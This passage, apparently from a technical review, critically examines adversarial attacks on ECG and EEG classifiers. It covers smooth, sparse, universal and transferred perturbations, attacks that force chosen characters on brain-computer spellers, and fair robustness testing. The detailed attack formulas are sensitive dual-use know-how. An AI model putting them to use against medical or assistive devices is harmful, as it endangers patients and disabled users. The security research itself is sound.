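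They first tried dynamic time warping, which compares two curves after stretching them in time to match. Earlier studies had found that it ranks the similarity of curves more like people do than point-by-point distances do. But it compares every reading in one curve with every reading in the other, and these ECGs had 9,000 readings, so each step took 12.28 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for roughness. The resulting ECG also had suspicious spikes.

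A perturbation has zero roughness when the differences between its successive readings are all equal, so it can be a straight ramp as well as a constant. Chen and colleagues describe it only as a constant, which would leave the shape of the ECG intact. A ramp that rises by 0.1 µV per reading would climb 0.9 mV over the 9,000 readings and still have zero roughness.

They ran 3,900 targeted attacks with each measure on a 34-layer residual network, using only ECGs that the network had classified correctly. One attack failed with roughness and 31 failed with the L2 norm, including 28 attempts to make an arrhythmia look normal. Because the perturbation has no size limit, these success rates mainly show that the search works. They cannot be compared with the 74% that Han and colleagues reached within a 10 µV limit.

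The lay viewers who preferred the smooth versions, described in the previous section, were judging resemblance. To test diagnosis, three cardiologists classified 12 original tracings and three attacked versions of each, 48 in all, in random order. All three gave every attacked ECG the same class as its original. This is a better test of the label than showing pairs, because nobody told the cardiologists which tracings belonged together.

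The test was also easy for the perturbations to pass, because the cardiologists judged the rhythm from the intervals between peaks and most of the changes were in the valleys between them. The jagged L2 versions therefore passed as easily as the smooth ones. A diagnosis that depends on the height of the ST segment or the presence of a P wave would have been a harder test. The cardiologists also thought that the subtle changes might be instrument noise, which suggests that they noticed some of them but were not alarmed.

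Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, extended smooth perturbations beyond ECGs to the UCR archive. They developed an attack that outperformed BIM, modified it to produce smoother perturbations and defined their own measure of smoothness. They found that the smooth perturbations were harder to detect, both by eye and with a neural network trained to detect them. The evidence for detection by eye is qualitative and comes from plotted examples. The test with a detection network is useful because in an automated system no person may look at the signal.

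### Keeping the statistics of the signal

Besides measuring the smoothness of the perturbation, one can compare properties of the whole signal before and after the attack. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) replaces the usual norm with limits on how far the signal's statistical features may move. It also allows polynomial transformations, which can rescale or bend the signal as well as add to it. For example, replacing each reading $x$ in millivolts by $1.02x - 0.01x^2$ raises a 1 mV peak by 10 µV and a 0.1 mV wave by about 2 µV. The altered signal keeps its shape, whereas FGSM would have moved both readings by the same amount.

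Matching statistics is by itself a weak guarantee of plausibility. Reversing an ECG in time does not change its mean, variance or any other statistic that ignores order, but it puts the P wave after the QRS complex. The polynomial helps prevent such reordering, because a simple polynomial applied equally to all readings cannot rearrange them. The framework also includes a method for certifying robustness, which means proving that no perturbation within a given limit changes the prediction. Such a proof covers every signal that satisfies the constraints, including any that a body could not produce.

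### A few channels for a few moments

A different restriction is to change only part of the window and leave the rest exactly as the recorder stored it. Feng, Wang and Ding (2021), in *SAGA*, limit both the number of channels and the number of time steps that an attack on EEG may touch. They write the perturbation as

$$\delta_{c,t} = a_c\,m_t\,d_{c,t},$$

where $a_c$ and $m_t$ are between 0 and 1 and most of them are zero. A sample changes only if both its channel and its time step are switched on.

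The attack starts with random channel weights $a_c$, time weights $m_t$ and a random free perturbation $d$, then updates them in turn. It takes a gradient step on all the channel weights, keeps the largest few and sets the others to zero. It does the same for the time weights, then takes a gradient step on $d$. The gradient for one channel weight is $\sum_t g_{c,t}\,m_t\,d_{c,t}$, where $g$ is the input gradient. This sum measures how much the loss would rise if the perturbation proposed for that channel became stronger.

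Feng and colleagues let the attack alter only samples that fell within both a chosen 5% of the channels and a chosen 5% of the time steps, or 0.25% of all samples. They tested two networks on three tasks: perceiving faces, imagining movements, and responding to sights and sounds. For comparison, they ran FGSM and iterative FGSM on randomly chosen channels and time steps, with the same maximum change. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

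| Task | Network | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | EEGNet | 94.12 | 70.59 | 70.59 | 0 |
| Faces | DeepConv | 85.29 | 61.76 | 58.82 | 0 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 99.4 | 88.89 | 88.89 | 11.11 |
| Motor imagery | DeepConv | 66.67 | 66.67 | 55.56 | 11.11 |
| Sights and sounds | EEGNet | 91.67 | 54.17 | 54.17 | 16.67 |
| Sights and sounds | DeepConv | 72.22 | 63.89 | 63.89 | 8.33 |

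SAGA lowered accuracy by 77 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for FGSM and 20 for the iterative version, both of which perturbed randomly chosen samples. The choice of samples clearly matters, but it is less clear whether SAGA's search is needed to find them. A simple rule, such as attacking the channels and moments with the largest gradients, would have been a stricter comparison. The test sets also look very small, because every accuracy for the face task is a multiple of 1/34 and every accuracy under attack for motor imagery is a multiple of 1/9.

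Sparse attacks have to make larger changes to the samples they alter. For EEGNet on the face task, Feng and colleagues measured the smallest change that brought accuracy to zero, as a percentage of the largest reading in the window. The last column below, calculated from the bottom row, shows what the change would be if it were inversely proportional to the number of samples altered.

| Channels and time steps allowed | Samples altered | Change needed | Inverse proportion |
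|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% | 42% | 27.5% |
| 3% | 0.09% | 15% | 12.2% |
| 4% | 0.16% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 6% | 0.36% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 7% | 0.49% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 8% | 0.64% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 9% | 0.81% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.00% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The two columns nearly agree from 4% upwards, as the linear argument for FGSM predicts, because the effect of a perturbation grows with its amplitude times the number of samples it changes. Below 4%, the attack needs a larger product of the two.

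Feng and colleagues infer from L2 norms that SAGA's perturbations are less noticeable, but the norms were at most 4% lower than those of iterative FGSM. They did not show the perturbed signals to viewers. The L2 norm is also a poor guide to how noticeable a perturbation is, because a short burst on three channels may be easier to see than a faint change across the whole signal.

Their physical motivation is the failure of a few electrodes, such as 3 out of 64. A loose electrode can briefly disturb a few channels, but it would not produce a waveform computed from the network's gradients. The perturbation is also no longer strictly sparse if software subtracts the average of all 64 electrodes as a reference, because a voltage $v$ at one electrode then changes its own channel by $63v/64$ and every other channel by $-v/64$.

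The attack on the face recordings selected channels close together on the head and time steps in short unbroken runs. Feng and colleagues attribute the clusters to neighbouring brain areas working together. Neighbouring sensors also pick up similar signals, which could explain the clusters by itself. The paper's map of the head is in femtotesla, a unit of magnetic field, so the face recordings apparently come from magnetic sensors rather than EEG electrodes.

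Chen and colleagues restricted only the duration of the perturbation. They shortened the attacked stretch of a 30-second ECG step by step to 5 seconds, reasoning that someone injecting a signal near the patient runs less risk if the injection is brief. The success rate usually fell a lot, but it hardly changed for attacks meant to make a normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or a noisy recording look like "other rhythm", a broad class that many signals could fit. It also fell more slowly when the target class was atrial fibrillation, perhaps because a single stretch of it is enough to label the whole recording.

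*Perturbing BEAMs* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared dense and sparse attacks on epilepsy classifiers that receive maps of the head showing the power of four brain rhythms at successive moments. The dense attack, a single FGSM step on every point of the maps, reached a top success rate of 59%. The sparse attack reached 80% under the same limit on distortion. It used an evolutionary search to choose a few moments and electrodes, and passed any change beyond the limit on to other electrodes. The sparse attack's advantage must come from its better search, because an ideal dense attack could copy any sparse perturbation by leaving the other points unchanged.

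Those perturbations also show that a restricted attack can fail on networks that take a different form of input. Yu and colleagues converted them back into EEG traces, which fooled networks that take the maps as input but fooled networks that take the EEG directly at most 1% of the time. A modified version reached 64% on the latter.

Restricting an attack to certain channels is most realistic when the channels belong to separate devices. In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) attacked a network that recognizes activities such as walking and cycling from sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle. The chest device also records an ECG. Their attacker controls only the ankle sensor and cannot read the other two, so a second network estimates the missing readings during the attack's training. They found that controlling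 the ankle sensor was enough to change the recognized activity. The ankle sensor was a favourable choice because it identified activities better on its own than either of the others did.

### Currents that spread across the head

Skin, skull and brain all conduct electricity, so a current source in the head changes the voltage at many electrodes at once, usually most strongly at those nearby. SAGA and FGSM perturbations do not account for this spread. *Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* therefore includes a model of how signals travel over the scalp in its attacks on EEGNet running in a wearable device. It reports a success rate of more than 50%.

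Han and colleagues' method of smoothing a perturbation over time can also be adapted to constrain it across electrodes. Let $s$ be the hidden signals of a few sources, and let $A$ be a matrix that gives the voltage each source produces at each electrode. The perturbation is then $\delta = As$, and the gradient with respect to $s$ is $A^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to $\delta$.

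Suppose one source produces a voltage of $\varepsilon$ at the nearest of three electrodes, half of that at the second and a quarter at the third. If the loss gradients there are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2 per microvolt, FGSM can shift each electrode by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, for a total increase of $0.9\varepsilon$ to first order. The source raises the voltage at all three electrodes, so it increases the loss by only $0.4\varepsilon - 0.15\varepsilon + 0.05\varepsilon = 0.3\varepsilon$. Restricting the attack to such a source weakens it most against networks that respond to differences between neighbouring electrodes. Real sources are more complicated, because they can raise the voltage on one side of the head while lowering it on another.

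A model of the head makes only a perturbation's spread across the electrodes realistic. Its course over time could still be one that no brain, muscle or loose electrode would produce, and checking that would require people who read EEG. The model may also be the wrong constraint for some attackers, because someone who tampers with a stored file or the wire from a single electrode doesn't have to follow it.

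### Moving through a learned representation

Rather than write down what an ECG may look like, one can train a network to learn it from recordings. An autoencoder has two parts: an encoder that turns a signal into a list of numbers, its representation, and a decoder that turns the list back into a signal. Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, perturb the representation of children's ECGs and decode the result:

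$$x_{\text{adv}} = \operatorname{Dec}(\operatorname{Enc}(x) + \eta).$$

PGD adjusts $\eta$, a perturbation to the representation that a decoder turns into an ECG, to mislead a network that detects a weakly pumping left ventricle. The decoder has learned to produce ECGs, so the hope is that small changes to the representation give signals that a heart could produce. However, the limit on $\eta$ doesn't translate directly into microvolts, and changing one number in the representation can alter the whole tracing.

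Some details of the attack make its size hard to judge. Yang and colleagues use 20 steps of 0.001 and a limit of 0.5. If $\eta$ starts at zero, it can reach only 0.02, so the limit has no effect. They also maximize the classification loss minus a multiple of the cosine similarity between the original and altered ECGs. As printed, this objective favors making the two ECGs less alike, the opposite of what they intend. Either the sign is wrong or they meant to use a distance instead of a similarity.

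Their evidence for plausibility is indirect. They used the attacked ECGs as extra training data, and for patients with pacemakers this improved the classifier more than training on ECGs with perturbed raw signals did. But the two attacks used the same numerical limit and step size for quantities with different units, so the raw perturbations may have been a less useful size for training. The formula for the raw version also smooths the perturbation after PGD has finished, which can weaken the perturbation.

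Altering the training ECGs also moved their average closer to the average of the unaltered test ECGs. For patients with the heart condition, the distance between the averages fell from 0.626 to 0.572. But the two sets overlapped slightly less well locally, with the divergence rising from 0.395 to 0.402. Closeness to the average is weak evidence of realism, since blurring every ECG towards a typical one could also achieve it.

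An autoencoder can also miss simple rules. This one produces the 12 leads as separate outputs, and nothing in the published attack forces lead III to equal lead II minus lead I. If the representation captures the signs of a weak ventricle, the attack may also add those signs to a healthy child's ECG. The original label would then no longer fit the altered ECG, and the classifier's new prediction would be correct. Yang and colleagues did not ask clinicians to read the altered ECGs. A blind reading like the one Chen and colleagues arranged would test whether the tracings look plausible, but even cardiologists might be unable to check the label, because they normally measure the ventricle's pumping with ultrasound.

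## Reusing a perturbation across windows, people and models

Most of the attacks described so far need the complete window before they can change its first reading, because each gradient entry depends on the rest of the window. This doesn't matter for a stored file, but in a live recording the window has already passed by the time the perturbation is ready, as Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*. With a one-second P300 window, the attacker couldn't compute the change to the first reading until a second after it was recorded.

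An attacker could prepare a perturbation for a linear classifier in advance, because the classifier's gradient is the same table of weights for every window, apart from a positive factor and a sign that depends on the class. Neural networks are not linear, but a prepared perturbation can still work on them if their gradients are similar enough from one window to the next.

### One change for each reading

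Overlapping windows cause a second problem, because a reading that appears in several windows can carry only one change. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* turns this into a definition. Its forecasting networks predict the next 96 values of a series from the last 96, and the window moves forward one reading at a time, so most readings appear in 96 windows. Let $v_t$ be the reading of one channel at time $t$, and $\delta^{(n)}_t$ the change it receives in window $n$. The perturbations are temporally unified if a single series $p$ exists such that

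$$\delta^{(n)}_t = p_t \ \text{ for every window } n \text{ that contains } v_t, \qquad |p_t| \le \varepsilon\,|v_t|.$$

To find $p$, the attack sums each reading's gradients over all the windows that contain it, then takes a small step along the sign of the sum. It does this ten times. Suppose three windows share a reading, with gradients of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. Separate attacks would raise the reading in the first window and lower it in the other two, for a total gain of $0.5\varepsilon$. The joint attack has to raise it in all three and gains only $0.1\varepsilon$.

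The experiments used an epsilon of 0.1, four networks and three datasets: electrical transformer readings, electricity consumption and road traffic. The joint attack raised the mean squared forecasting error on these datasets by an average of 10.9%, 25.7% and 9.5%, respectively. The best competing attacks raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%, but they computed each window's perturbation separately, then picked one of the conflicting changes for each reading at random. Averaging the conflicting changes would have been a stronger comparison.

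The rule greatly weakens the attack. For one network on the traffic data, FGSM raised the error by 86% when every window could have its own perturbation, while the joint attack raised it by 15%. The attack also still needs future readings, because the gradient for one reading comes partly from windows ending as many as 95 readings later, and the loss compares their forecasts with the 96 values that follow each window. It therefore suits someone altering a stored series. The paper leaves classification to later work, although Fink and colleagues' attack on consecutive beam-loss windows followed the same principle.

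### One gradient problem for many windows

A universal perturbation avoids both the wait and the need for a new computation each time. It is a single table $v$, computed from recorded windows and then added unchanged to new ones. The attacker maximizes the average loss over $n$ recorded windows:

$$\max_{|v_{c,t}|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i+v,\,y_i).$$

The gradient with respect to $v$ is the average of the input gradients at the perturbed windows, so the attacker can use the same kind of steps and clipping as before. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient at $v=0$, then to first order the best universal perturbation is $\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(\bar g)$, which raises the average loss by $\varepsilon\sum|\bar g_{c,t}|$. Using a separate perturbation for each window would raise it by the average of $\varepsilon\sum|g^{(i)}_{c,t}|$, which is at least as large because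 gradients with opposite signs cancel in $\bar g$.

With two classes, some of this cancelling is hard to avoid. Adding $v$ to the input of a linear classifier shifts the score of every window by the same amount. Raising the scores causes the classifier to misclassify negative windows as positive, but it also moves positive windows further from the decision boundary. At most, a universal perturbation can push every window into one class.

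Liu and colleagues tested universal perturbations on the three EEG tasks and three networks that Zhang and Wu had used. Their method, total loss minimization, applies gradient descent to small batches of training windows and clips $v$ to ±0.2 after each step. It uses the network's own predictions instead of true labels. They compared it with an older method from image research that goes through the windows one by one. Whenever $v$ fails to fool the network, the older method uses DeepFool to look for the smallest extra change that would move the window across the boundary between classes, adds that change to $v$ and clips the result.

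The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, as a percentage. The networks were trained and tested on data from the same people.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | Random noise | DeepFool method | Total loss minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 79 | 79 | 51 | 50 |
| P300 | DeepCNN | 78 | 78 | 51 | 50 |
| P300 | ShallowCNN | 75 | 74 | 62 | 51 |
| ERN | EEGNet | 73 | 64 | 51 | 50 |
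| ERN | DeepCNN | 65 | 65 | 55 | 52 |
| ERN | ShallowCNN | 68 | 67 | 57 | 53 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 61 | 48 | 29 | 25 |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 50 | 47 | 35 | 26 |
| Motor imagery | ShallowCNN | 74 | 68 | 29 | 25 |

Balanced accuracy falls no further than about 50% with two classes and 25% with four, the score of a network that always gives the same answer. On P300, raw accuracy fell to 17–20%, about the share of flashes that show the target, so the networks were classifying almost every flash as a target. Zhang and Wu's separate perturbations for each window had lowered EEGNet's balanced accuracy to 22%, because they could push each window away from its own class.

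The perturbations also worked on new people. Liu and colleagues left out one person at a time and used only the other people's data to train the network and compute the perturbation. Balanced accuracy for the person left out fell to 50% on P300 and ERN and 25% on motor imagery for every network they attacked. Perturbations aimed at a chosen class made the networks put 83% to 100% of windows into that class.

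The comparison between the two methods is uneven, since the DeepFool method could stop once it fooled 80% of the windows and had at most 10 passes through the data, while total loss minimization had up to 500. The noise control is also a little weak, because Liu and colleagues clipped their Gaussian noise at ±0.2, which gives it about half the power of a perturbation that moves every sample by 0.2. Their epsilon is twice Zhang and Wu's on P300 and ERN and four times as large on motor imagery, where noise alone lowered EEGNet's performance by 13 points.

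A smaller perturbation might have been enough. Adding a penalty on the L2 norm raised the SNR on P300 from about 15 dB to 20–21 dB, while mean raw accuracy under attack rose only from 17.2% to 17.9%. Liu and colleagues report that their perturbations are usually smaller than DeepFool's, but the SNRs they quote match the version with the penalty. Without the penalty, their P300 perturbations were larger than DeepFool's.

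A simpler version of the perturbation, with the same waveform on every channel, was weaker. ShallowCNN's motor imagery accuracy stayed at 74%, possibly because its spatial filters respond to differences between channels, and adding the same waveform to every channel doesn't change those differences.

### Two spellers

A speller lets someone type by looking at characters on a screen while a computer reads their EEG. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* computed fixed perturbations for two kinds of speller. It attacked conventional pipelines with separate steps for feature extraction and classification rather than neural networks, but the researchers could still compute gradients through these pipelines.

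The P300 speller shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns in random order. A classifier decides which row and which column evoked a P300, and the speller types the character where they cross. To make an ordinary flash look like a target, the researchers took every non-target window in the training data, $N$, and added up gradients of equal length:

$$\tilde P = -\sum_{x \in N}\frac{\nabla_x L(x,\text{target})}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x,\text{target})\rVert_2}.$$

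Dividing by the norm prevents a few windows with large gradients from dominating the sum. The published formula omits the minus sign, but without it the perturbation would make a target less likely. The method then filters the sum to 0.1–15 Hz, keeps the first 350 milliseconds, scales each channel to an L2 norm of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5. This fixes the energy in each channel instead of limiting each sample. At 240 samples per second, each channel has 84 samples, so the typical change per sample is 0.5/√84, or about 5% of a standard deviation.

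They tested two people with 100 characters each and tried to force each of the 36 characters in turn. The table gives the percentage of characters that matched what the user or the attacker intended.

| Person | Repeats of each flash | User's character, clean | User's character, noise | User's character, attacked | Attacker's character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 64 | 65 | 7 | 83 |
| A | 15 | 91 | 92 | 4 | 95 |
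| B | 5 | 79 | 79 | 11 | 71 |
| B | 15 | 93 | 91 | 5 | 91 |

Even a perfect attack would leave the user with about 3% spelling accuracy, because the forced character would match the intended one 1 time in 36. Repeating the flashes makes the speller more accurate, but it also makes the attack more reliable, because the perturbation repeats too. The method computes only one gradient per window and assumes an almost linear classifier, so its success suggests that the gradients were similar across windows.

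The second speller, described earlier, identifies 40 characters by their flicker rates. The researchers used gradient descent to compute one perturbation per character from 40 of a person's recordings, stopping when the SNR fell to 25 dB, and tested each on 200 others. They chose the eight people, out of 35, for whom the speller worked best. The attacker's character appeared at least 95% of the time for four of them, and 91%, 75%, 58% and 17% of the time for the other four.

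A sine wave at a randomly chosen flicker rate, with about the same power as the attack, also cut accuracy, from 80–90% to 48–84%. The three people most affected by the sine wave were also those on whom the attack always worked, and the person least affected was the one on whom it worked 17% of the time.

Both attacks used recordings from the person under attack. The P300 is a single wave at a set time after a flash, so its perturbation also had to start at the right moment, and the effect faded quickly as the delay grew. The flicker perturbation tolerated delays fairly well because a shifted sine wave keeps the same frequency.

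### A universal ECG perturbation that resembles disease

ECG windows usually have no such common starting point. PTB-XL recordings begin anywhere in the heartbeat, and heart rates differ, so a fixed perturbation falls on a different part of the beat in each recording. Jia and Liao built their universal perturbation, SCAR, for PTB-XL. They wanted a change that a doctor might mistake for a sign of disease, because a doctor would dismiss jagged noise as an artefact.

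SCAR limits changes to 0.1 mV in the limb leads and V1 and to 0.2 mV in V2 to V6. Han and colleagues smoothed the perturbation, but Jia and Liao smooth the gradient. At each step they remove frequencies above 15 Hz from the average gradient, smooth it over 25 readings (50 milliseconds) to get $g'$, and update

$$v \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\!\left(v + \alpha\,\frac{g'}{\lVert g'\rVert_2}\right),$$

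where clipping applies each lead's own limit. A sum of smooth steps is smooth, although clipping can leave corners where the perturbation reaches its limit.

The table compares SCAR with the universal DeepFool method under the same limits, giving the percentage of predictions that changed. The DeepFool perturbation, however, was filtered only at the end.

| Data | Network | DeepFool, filtered at the end | SCAR |
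|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | convolutional network used to compute the perturbation | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| PTB-XL | residual network | 16.6 | 58.1 |
| PTB-XL | convolutional network with a transformer | 34.8 | 31.0 |
| CPSC2018 | convolutional network | 25.3 | 29.2 |
| Chapman-Shaoxing | convolutional network | 31.1 | 35.4 |

SCAR's advantage is small or negative on every model except the residual network, and on the other two ECG collections it changes only about a third of the predictions. The experiments also lack a control for size. With limits this large, the perturbation can have almost half the power of the ECG in some leads, so a random smooth wave of the same size might also change many predictions.

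Jia and Liao say that a limit of 10 µV, as Han and colleagues used, is too small for a universal ECG perturbation because heartbeats vary so much between people. This is plausible, since gradients from different recordings partly cancel and a universal perturbation therefore needs a larger amplitude for the same effect. But their experiments don't test the claim, because they varied only the limit for V2 to V6, starting at 20 µV, and kept the other seven leads at 100 µV. A test would hold all 12 leads to 10 µV, then raise the limit step by step.

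Of the ECGs that SCAR made the network misclassify, 90.2% were classified as myocardial infarction (heart attack), even though the attack didn't target that class. A perturbation that shifts every window in the same direction often pushes most of them into one class, as the EEG results showed, although the DeepFool perturbation spread its errors over several. Jia and Liao attribute the infarction classifications to a raised ST segment, a classic sign of infarction, which they show in an enlarged example. But the perturbation doesn't follow the heartbeat, so it must raise the ST segment in some beats and alter other waves elsewhere. It is therefore unclear how many of the altered ECGs look like an infarction throughout.

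If a careful cardiologist would also diagnose an infarction from many of the altered ECGs, those ECGs may not be adversarial examples at all. The patient's heart has not changed, so in that sense the label is the same, but the network receives only the tracing and has classified that correctly. Jia and Liao's own check supports this possibility, because their cardiologists found changes below 0.2 mV consistent with plausible disease, specifically ST elevation. Such an altered ECG is a real danger to a patient, but it is weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier. A blind reading like the one Chen and colleagues arranged could separate the two cases, because any altered ECGs that the cardiologists still called normal would count as the network's errors.

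The same doubt affects the training experiment, in which Jia and Liao trained networks on PGD examples, SCAR examples or both. The network trained on PGD examples resisted SCAR in 90.2% of cases, while the one trained on SCAR examples resisted PGD in only 3.0%, less than an ordinary network's 4.1%. Jia and Liao recommend training on both as the best balance. It gave 90.2% resistance to SCAR, the same as PGD training alone, and 71.2% accuracy on clean ECGs. The 90.2% probably counts unchanged predictions rather than correct ones, since it is higher than the clean accuracy. Their results do not show that SCAR examples improved resistance to SCAR. If some of those examples do look like infarctions, training a network to call them normal could teach it to overlook ST elevation.

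### Computing the perturbation on a different network

A perturbation transfers if it fools a network other than the one that supplied its gradients. Let $g$ be the target network's input gradient and $h$ that of a substitute. An FGSM perturbation from the substitute raises the target's loss by about

$$\varepsilon\sum_{c,t} g_{c,t}\operatorname{sign}(h_{c,t}) = (2a-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_{c,t}|g_{c,t}|,$$

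where $a$ is the share of $\sum|g_{c,t}|$ at samples where the two gradients have the same sign. If $a$ is 1, the attack is as strong as a white-box attack, and if it is 0.5, there is no effect. Modest agreement is enough to beat random noise. In the earlier linear example with 5,632 samples, an $a$ of 0.6 would shift the score by 0.056, about 15 times as much as noise typically does.

Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose the gradients of the loss for two samples are 1 and 0.1 in the substitute, and 0.1 and −1 in the target. The substitute's perturbation raises both samples, which lowers the target's loss by $0.9\varepsilon$. The target's perturbation raises the first sample and lowers the second, which raises the substitute's loss by $0.9\varepsilon$.

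Zhang and Wu trained substitute models on the same EEG windows as their target models. The table gives the target's balanced accuracy in per cent, at the same epsilons as in the white-box attack.

| Dataset | Target | Clean | White-box | From EEGNet | From DeepCNN | From ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 79.2 | 22.0 | 24.9 | 30.2 | 65.4 |
| P300 | DeepCNN | 80.5 | 22.8 | 37.2 | 31.2 | 67.3 |
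| P300 | ShallowCNN | 76.7 | 24.2 | 61.8 | 58.9 | 33.4 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 67.0 | 15.7 | 23.1 | 47.6 | 35.9 |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 53.2 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 35.9 |
| Motor imagery | ShallowCNN | 75.1 | 17.3 | 61.8 | 56.4 | 23.0 |

A substitute model usually worked best when it had the same design as the target, but how much a similar design helped depended on the task. On P300, perturbations transferred easily between EEGNet and DeepCNN but not from either to ShallowCNN, which fits Zhang and Wu's finding that the first two had similar perturbation spectra. On motor imagery, ShallowCNN's perturbations worked well on EEGNet, but EEGNet's worked poorly on ShallowCNN. DeepCNN was also more vulnerable to perturbations from ShallowCNN than to those from a second DeepCNN.

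In a harder test, Zhang and Wu trained the substitute without the target's training data. They trained each target on most of the people in a dataset and gave the attacker EEG recordings from only one or two others, labeled with the target's predictions. On P300, EEGNet's balanced accuracy fell from 71.8% to 41.9% with an EEGNet substitute and to about 55% with the other substitutes. On motor imagery, DeepCNN's fell only from 51.9% to about 44% with any substitute.

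Liu and colleagues found that their universal perturbations could also lower the accuracy of conventional pipelines that combine spatial filtering with logistic regression. On P300, balanced accuracy fell from 73% to between 56% and 68%, and on ERN it hardly changed. On motor imagery it fell from 58% to about 27%, but random noise of the same maximum size lowered it about as much. With an epsilon of 0.05, the noise had almost no effect, while the universal perturbations still lowered accuracy to between 42% and 52%.

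### Starting from a public EEG encoder

Many EEG classifiers may soon share a large part of their weights. An EEG foundation model is a network trained on large and varied collections of recordings. Its developers often publish the encoder, which turns a window into a list of numbers, and other people build private classifiers on it. They can keep the encoder fixed and train only a linear classifier on its output (linear probing), or continue training the whole network (full fine-tuning).

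*SW-ProxyCE* tests whether perturbations computed on a public encoder fool the private classifiers, without sending them a single query. The encoder has no classes of its own, so the attack builds a stand-in from 20 labelled windows per class:

1. Run the labelled windows through the encoder to get their representations.
2. Rescale the representations so that directions in which windows of the same class vary a lot count for less.
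3. Average the rescaled representations of each class to get its prototype.
4. Score the window under attack by its cosine similarity to each prototype, and turn the scores into a cross-entropy loss.
5. Take one FGSM step on that loss, with an epsilon of 0.1 on z-normalized EEG.

With so few windows, the variances in line 2 are unreliable, and the method would greatly enlarge any direction whose variance was estimated too low. It therefore moves every variance 40% of the way towards the average. In tests on motor imagery, this increased the average drop in balanced accuracy from 13.6 to 20.1 percentage points.

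The main tests covered three general encoders and three tasks: motor imagery, emotion recognition and seizure detection. Balanced accuracy fell by 22.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for an attack that only pushes the representation away from its original value. The average drop was 31.8 points for linear probing and 14.0 for full fine-tuning. A fourth encoder, MIRepNet, handles only motor imagery. The next table shows the motor imagery results for classifiers trained and tested on the same person; guessing would score 25%.

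| Encoder | Private classifier | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | linear probing | 54.4 | 54.4 | 2.2 |
| LaBraM | full fine-tuning | 49.8 | 49.0 | 4.6 |
| Neuro-GPT | linear probing | 51.6 | 50.8 | 11.1 |
| Neuro-GPT | full fine-tuning | 50.2 | 50.0 | 26.0 |
| CBraMod | linear probing | 50.2 | 50.0 | 1.4 |
| CBraMod | full fine-tuning | 56.4 | 56.0 | 49.0 |
| MIRepNet | linear probing | 56.9 | 55.0 | 9.4 |
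| MIRepNet | full fine-tuning | 70.5 | 70.4 | 10.6 |

Fine-tuning nearly stopped the attack on CBraMod but barely affected it on LaBraM and MIRepNet. A likely reason is that fine-tuning changed the gradients of some encoders much more than others, but the paper doesn't compare the gradients before and after.

Some of the other drops are harder to interpret. On the emotion task, random noise alone lowered one LaBraM classifier's score from 78.3% to 61.0%, and the attack lowered it to 29.5%. One seizure detector scored only 54.0% on clean EEG from new people, barely better than guessing, so fooling it shows little about the attack.

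The labelled windows could come from a different dataset. With 74 windows per class from one person in another motor imagery collection, balanced accuracy on new people fell by 16.7 points on average, compared with 30.3 points when using 100 windows per class from the original collection.

Repeating the step helped less than it often does in white-box attacks. Average balanced accuracy was 37.5% after one FGSM step and 34.4% after PGD. Similarly, BIM lost most of its advantage over FGSM on Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' second network. PGD was sometimes weaker than FGSM, as on the CBraMod classifier with linear probing in the table, where balanced accuracy was 1.4% after FGSM and 12.9% after PGD. The extra steps follow the curvature of the stand-in's loss, which may differ from that of the private classifier's loss.

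## Testing classifiers and training them against perturbations

Developers can use the perturbations that fool a classifier to compare it with other classifiers or to retrain it. Either way, the result depends on how good the attack is.

### Designing a fair test

A test needs several epsilons, including small ones. In *AERIAL*, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet classify four kinds of imagined movement from clean EEG with 57.4% and 57.7% accuracy. PGD with an epsilon of 0.005 on standardized input lowers EEGNet's accuracy to 22.8%, about chance level, but ShallowConvNet's only to 42.4%. Zhang and Wu had attacked a similar pair of networks with an epsilon ten times as large, and the accuracies of the two ended within two percentage points of each other.

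The drop in accuracy can also mislead when it is reported without the clean accuracy. *AERIAL* tests whether shrinking a network for use in small devices makes it more robust. Removing half of EEGNet's weights or storing its numbers with 8 bits left accuracy under attack at 22–24%, so neither was a defence. Removing 70% of the weights left 26.0% accuracy on clean EEG and 24.0% under attack. The drop was only two points because accuracy was already very low without the attack.

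Each attack needs a control, ideally random changes of plus or minus epsilon like Zhang and Wu's, added at the same point in the pipeline as the attack. Studies should also run an iterative attack such as PGD alongside single-step FGSM, to measure how much weaker FGSM is. *AERIAL* uses PGD with 20 steps and five random starts, after a pilot in which 10, 20 and 50 steps gave the same accuracy. It found that FGSM was less than one point weaker than PGD at every epsilon.

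The test windows should also come from different people than the training windows, or at least from a different day. A random split can put neighbouring stretches of one recording in both the training and test sets. *AERIAL* trains on one session and tests on another from the same nine people, which measures how well a decoder works on a new day but not how well it works for a new user.

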